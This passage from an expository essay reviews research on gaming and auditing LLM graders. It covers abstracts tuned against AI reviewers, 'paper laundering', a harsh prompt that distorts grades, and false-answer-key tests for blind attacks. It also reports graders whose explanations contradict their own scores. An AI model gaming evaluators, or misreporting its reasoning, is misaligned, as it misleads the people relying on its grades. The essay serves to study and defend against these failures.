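An author can raise a grade without writing anything to the grader. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the abstracts of research papers, about 3.5% of the text. In each of five rounds, a language model wrote several new versions of the abstract, an AI reviewer rated the paper with each one, and the highest-rated version became the starting point for the next round. This took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

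One rewriting strategy kept the abstract's meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the paper's contribution. The main test used 80 papers that two conferences had rejected, with eight AI reviews of each paper before its abstract was changed and eight after.

With the best of the three strategies, the average rating rose for more than 60% of the papers, and the rise was statistically significant for about 38%. Among these successes, the rating rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Those averages leave out the papers on which the attack failed, so an author should expect a smaller gain. Picking the best of three strategies also makes a false success more likely, but at a 5% significance level chance alone would produce one on at most about 15% of papers.

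Better writing doesn't seem to explain the gains. The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, although the experiments were the same. The strategy that preserved the abstract's meaning also worked, not only exaggeration, which might mislead a human reviewer too. The attack was weaker on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, perhaps because the abstract is a smaller part of a longer text. Scores rose significantly for 20% of these papers with Gemini 3 Flash and for only one with GPT 5.4 Mini.

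Rewriting the whole paper can also raise its grade. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which a language model rewrites a paper once, with no hidden text and no search for the best version. This breaks no current conference policy, since authors may use AI to improve their writing. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) objects that an unrestricted rewrite doesn't separate scientific content from presentation, so some of the gain could be deserved.

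*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, reports that content-preserving rewrites raised scores by an average of 0.45 points in one study. Another study kept the scientific evidence fixed and repeatedly revised the presentation in response to AI reviews. These revisions succeeded 75.1% of the time across three AI reviewers, with an average gain of 1.21 points out of 10.

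An abstract tuned against an AI reviewer contains no instruction and reads like ordinarily edited prose, so even a perfect detector of injected instructions would give it a clear reading. One could still call the abstract an injection, since its author wrote it to change the rating.

The teacher's own instructions can also make a grade depart from the rubric. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models grade the computer-vision exams of 570 students. Two people had already graded each exam out of 35, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points.

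The researchers then replaced the prompt's neutral opening with a short "strict" one. It told the grader to be harsh, to give flawed work the lowest defensible score, and to "never give partial credit" for a task that doesn't run correctly. With this opening, 14 of 17 open-weight models differed from the average human score by a mean of at least 8 points, and three of them gave nearly every student zero.

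The opening contradicted the rubric, which awarded partial credit. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, the grader's explanations listed partial credit for 20% and 43%, respectively, of the submissions it scored zero. A teacher who read only the explanations would have thought the grader was following the rubric.

The leading closed models were much less sensitive. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error rose from 1.86 to 2.75 points and GPT-5.5's from 2.43 to 4.43. On a machine-learning exam from another course, the same opening made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse but seven better, because most of them had been marking that exam too generously. A school can't tell whether such a sentence will make its grader better or worse without comparing the grades with human marks on the same exam.

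None of this should trigger an injection detector, since every submission could be clean. Attention Tracker might even give a clearer reading with the strict opening, because the sentence that distorts the grade is part of the grading instructions, so attention to it could count as attention to the instructions.

### Whether a grader uses the criteria separately

A grader might still represent the rubric accurately in its hidden states. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) tests whether that is enough, using 25 open-weight models and 75 responses from a Taiwanese test of English writing. The test has six criteria, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion, though not every task uses all of them.

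The researchers took 26 highly rated responses and had a language model make each one worse on a single criterion. Two trained human raters confirmed which criterion had worsened. For each criterion, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of the worsened responses from that of the originals. The resulting list of numbers, called a direction, should represent improvement on that criterion, such as better grammar. They then added this direction to the model's hidden states while it graded, a technique called steering.

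To measure the effect, they computed an expected score from the probability the model gave each possible score. A model that gives scores of 3 and 4 a 50% probability each has an expected score of 3.5. If steering towards better grammar raised this to 3.8, the effect would be 0.3 points.

If the model used the criteria separately, steering towards better grammar should help a response with bad grammar much more than steering towards better vocabulary would. But across the 25 models, the matching direction beat a mismatched one by only 0.0074 points, or 1.74% of its own effect. The advantage was still only 8.3% among the quarter of directions measured most reliably. The direction for spelling and punctuation was the strongest all-purpose way to raise a score.

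The hidden states also contained more information about quality than the models used. On the longest writing task, a probe at the best layer explained an average of 77% of the variation in human scores. The models' own scores correlated only modestly with the human scores, with a median of 0.41 across all responses.

These results don't prove that graders ignore their rubrics. The models had at most about 10 billion parameters and no instruction training, so they are unlike the graders that schools would use. Each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses. The experiment also measured one overall score, and a fair grader that added up marks for grammar and vocabulary would give a higher total if either improved. However, the worsened responses started with good vocabulary, so there should have been less to gain from improving it further.

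Huang and colleagues also note that human raters let a general impression affect their marks for separate criteria, and that the models may have learned this from them. The experiment still weakens one argument for trusting a clear reading. High attention to the rubric, or a probe that finds the rubric's criteria in the hidden states, doesn't establish that the score depends on each criterion as the rubric specifies.

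### From following the rubric to the right grade

A rubric describes what good work looks like, but graders still have to decide how good is good enough for each mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models used the same rubric to grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. This 219-point gap is a difference in how good an essay had to be to earn a given mark. The models' correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56) do not reflect this gap, because correlation ignores a constant difference. A grader that scored every essay exactly 100 points below the human score would still have a perfect correlation. The models' typical error ranged from 165 to 243 points.

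A difference in severity matters most at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one of the more severe models failed essays that the human scores would have passed, and these made up 56% of all the essays. After a correction based on 100 human-scored essays, this fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed. About a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the line. (The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they contain errors too.)

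Trained human raters differ much less in severity than models do. On four sets of English essays, the average marks of two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most lenient and most severe models was 15% to 33%. A grader's severity affects honest and dishonest students alike and has nothing to do with injected text, so reading the grader's attention to the submission can't reveal it, and a comparison with human marks is needed.

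### Using a signal to decide what people check

Supporters of these detectors can make a good argument that nobody needs a certificate. Teachers have limited time, and a signal that doesn't certify any grade can still help them choose which submissions to check. In the worked example, a teacher who checked the 590 flagged submissions would find about 104 wrong grades, compared with about 62 in a random 590.

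A signal trained to find errors could do better than one trained to find injections. Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested such a signal in *Auditing the Judge*. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and then judged whether their own answers were correct. The researchers trained a probe on the outputs of 32 attention heads, recorded just before the verdict, to predict whether the answer was wrong. They compared the probe with the model's confidence, defined as the probability it gave to the verdict "yes".

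They assumed that people could check only 5% of the answers, and measured how many of the errors were in that 5%. The probe found more errors than the model's confidence did for all three models on both sets of problems, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. A formula from the paper gives the error rate among the answers that nobody checks:

π (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here π is the share of answers that are wrong, R is the share of errors that checking finds, and b is the share of answers that people check. In the best case, 6.1% of Gemma 3 12B's answers were wrong. Checking the 5% that the probe ranked as most doubtful found 48.7% of the errors, which left an error rate of 0.061 × 0.513 / 0.95, or 3.3%, among the unchecked answers. Choosing the 5% by the model's confidence instead found 26.3% of the errors and left a rate of 4.7%.

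The same study also has the clearest example of a signal that helps people choose which answers to check but doesn't certify the rest. On the harder problems, 49.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were wrong. The figures imply that nearly every answer the probe selected for checking was wrong, so the teacher would have wasted very little time on correct answers. But about 47% of the remaining answers were also wrong. When there are far more errors than people can check, even a perfect selection leaves most of them unchecked.

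AUROC was a poor guide to this use because it reflects performance at every possible amount of checking, including more than any school could do. For Qwen2.5 7B on the easier problems, the probe's AUROC was slightly lower than that of the model's confidence (0.858 against 0.873), a difference too small to be conclusive. But with 5% of answers checked, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the model's confidence did.

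The probe lost its advantage when the researchers trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other. Its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on problems from the same set as the test problems. In five of six cases, the model's own confidence, which needs no training, now did better. The two sets also differed in the model's numerical precision and the maximum length of its answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of problems alone.

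Gulati and Wunder describe the probe as a way to decide which answers to check, "not a certification of answer correctness", and say that users must validate it again after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs. They didn't consider attempts to fool the probe. Training it took thousands of answers with known solutions, which are easy to get for mathematics problems but harder to get for essays.

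A similar probe for grading errors, if a school could build one, could help more than an injection detector. If it also flagged 590 of the 10,000 submissions but caught 40% of the wrong grades, the error rate among the rest would be 6.7%, compared with 10.0% with the injection detector and 10.5% across all submissions.

### Grading again with a false answer key

Deleting a suspicious passage and regrading the submission tests whether that passage affected the grade, but someone has to suspect the passage first. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) change the answer key instead of the submission. Their method needs no access to the grader's internals, so it also works on hosted models.

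The method targets "blind attacks", in which the grader's verdict doesn't depend on the correct answer. Suppose a question asks which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics. The software grades the submission once with the true key, "Salt Lake City", and once with an absurd one, such as "Penguin". An honest correct answer should pass only with the true key. If a submission passes with both, the grader isn't comparing it with the key.

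| Result with the true key | Result with the false key | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Correct answer |
| Correct | Correct | Attack |
| Wrong | Either | Wrong answer |

The researchers used 600 questions from six datasets. For each question, they prepared a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack. The attack was the question in slightly different words, because modern models had been fairly resistant to direct commands in early experiments.

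| Grader | Attacks accepted with the true key only | Attacks accepted after both gradings | Correct answers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 21.2% | 2.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 44.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 5.5% | 62.5% |

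The method worked very well with the stronger models and poorly with most of the small ones. With Llama 3.1 8B as the grader, it would have flagged more than half of the students who answered correctly.

The prompts make these results hard to generalise. Under both, the grader was to output 1, meaning correct, if the submission "aligns with the question", and under the false-key prompt a paraphrase of the question also counted. A reworded question meets that criterion, so a grader that accepted it was arguably following instructions. This may explain why the stronger models accepted nearly all the attacks with the true key. For the same reason, the high detection rates may not carry over to injected commands or fabricated graded examples.

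In principle, the method should catch any injection that makes the grader ignore the key, but it could miss one that only adds points to an honest score. Suppose an answer deserves 2 out of 3 with the true key and 0 with the false one, and an injection adds a point under any key. The grader then gives 3 with the true key and 1 with the false one. The large drop looks like honest grading, even though the grade is too high.

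Essays are harder still, because they have no single correct answer to replace. A school could substitute the rubric from another assignment, but a well-written essay would earn marks for grammar and structure under almost any rubric. A good grade under the wrong rubric therefore wouldn't prove an attack.

Passing this test is more relevant than a low attention reading to whether a grader free of injected influence also follows the rubric, because a pass shows that changing the standard changes the grade. It doesn't show that the grade is right, since a grader that takes a fifth off every score would still give far lower scores with a false key and so would pass. Liu, Kondo and colleagues say future work should compare the method's judgments with human ones.

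### What a justified certificate would contain

A meaningful certificate would make a claim about a group of grades under stated conditions. It would specify the exact version of the grader and its prompt, and it would expire when either changed. Schools can check a hosted model for changes by regrading a fixed set of essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 20 such essays were usually enough to detect four of five changes of model version, while the smallest change needed about 100. The provider also withdrew one of the models from the researcher's account during the study, which would have made any certificate for that grader useless.

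The certificate would also specify the course, the rubric and the range of lengths it covers. Habibullah and colleagues' strict opening improved seven graders on one exam but none of the 17 on the other, so good results on one exam can't be assumed to carry over to another.

The certificate would next list the attacks that the school had tested and the share of each that the detector missed. It would need separate figures for commands, fabricated graded examples and text tuned against an AI grader. If the school hadn't tested one of these, it would have to note that on the certificate.

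The central part of the certificate would be a bound on the error rate. The school has to decide what counts as an error, such as a grade more than one point from the human mark, and then have people mark a random sample of the submissions that passed the detector. If 30 of 300 grades were wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 7% and 14%. If none were wrong, it could still be as high as about 1%. Marking only the flagged submissions wouldn't help, since the certificate covers the ones that passed.

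Finally, the certificate would report how well the grader agrees with human marks, and how well people agree with each other. It should give the average difference as well as the correlation, because a grader can rank answers well and still mark too severely. The differences between human graders also help determine how large a difference should count as an error. In Habibullah and colleagues' computer-vision exam, the average gap between two human graders ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points out of 35, depending on the pair, so a limit of one point would count many ordinary human marks as errors.

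An invented example might read: "We tested this model version and prompt on first-year chemistry answers of up to 300 words. Of 300 randomly chosen grades that passed screening, 12 differed from the agreed human mark by more than one point, so the error rate is probably between 2% and 7%. In tests, the detector missed 5% of injected commands and 22% of fabricated examples. We did not test other attacks." It would also give the average difference from the human marks and the usual gap between two human graders.

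Even with this certificate, a student couldn't tell whether their own grade was wrong. The certificate also wouldn't save work for every school. A national exam board could mark 300 answers by hand to cover many thousands of students, but a teacher with a class of 60 would have to mark the whole class and still have too few answers for a tight bound on the error rate of future grades.
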